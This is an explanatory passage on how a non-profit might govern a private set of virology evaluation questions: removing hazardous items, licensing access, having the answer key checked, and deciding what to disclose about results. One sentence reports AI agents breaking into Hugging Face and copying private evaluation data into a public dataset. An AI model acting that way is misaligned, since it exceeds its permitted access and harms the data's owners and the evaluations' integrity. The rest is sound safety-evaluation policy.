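A non-profit collects 200 virology questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Outside biosecurity experts classify 160 as ordinary laboratory practice, 30 as borderline and 10 as clearly hazardous.

The non-profit deletes the ten hazardous questions. WMDP's developers learned something from their 122 private questions, but ten are too few to measure anything, and storing them risks a leak. According to Heldt and colleagues, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

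Government institutes and developers can apply to use the remaining 190 questions, under a contract that forbids training on them. The non-profit publishes the number of questions, their writers' qualifications, human experts' scores and two redacted examples. It also restricts the 160 ordinary questions, at least at first. Each question may be harmless alone, but together they could be good training material for a model that coaches people through virus experiments.

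An independent panel of virologists checks the answer key and publishes a short statement of its findings. This check matters more now that some models outscore human experts on such questions. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models' answers consistently differed from its experts' answers, and outsiders can't tell which are right without seeing the question.

The non-profit's board makes the final decision, with advice from a lawyer on export controls. An outside biosecurity reviewer can veto a release but can't order one. This favours caution, which is reasonable when a mistake could contribute to an epidemic.

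The results also affect how much to disclose. If a developer cites a low score as proof of safety, the panel should see more of the evidence, including transcripts and elicitation methods, because a careless test would produce the same score. If a model does alarmingly well, the public report should give the overall level of risk but not which kinds of question the model answered best. The board reviews the restrictions every year. Once leading models answer nearly all of the 160 ordinary questions correctly, the set will no longer distinguish between them, and contamination will stop being a reason to keep the questions secret. The board could then publish them if a new training experiment, like the one for the cyber tasks, shows that they add little to what a model can learn from textbooks.
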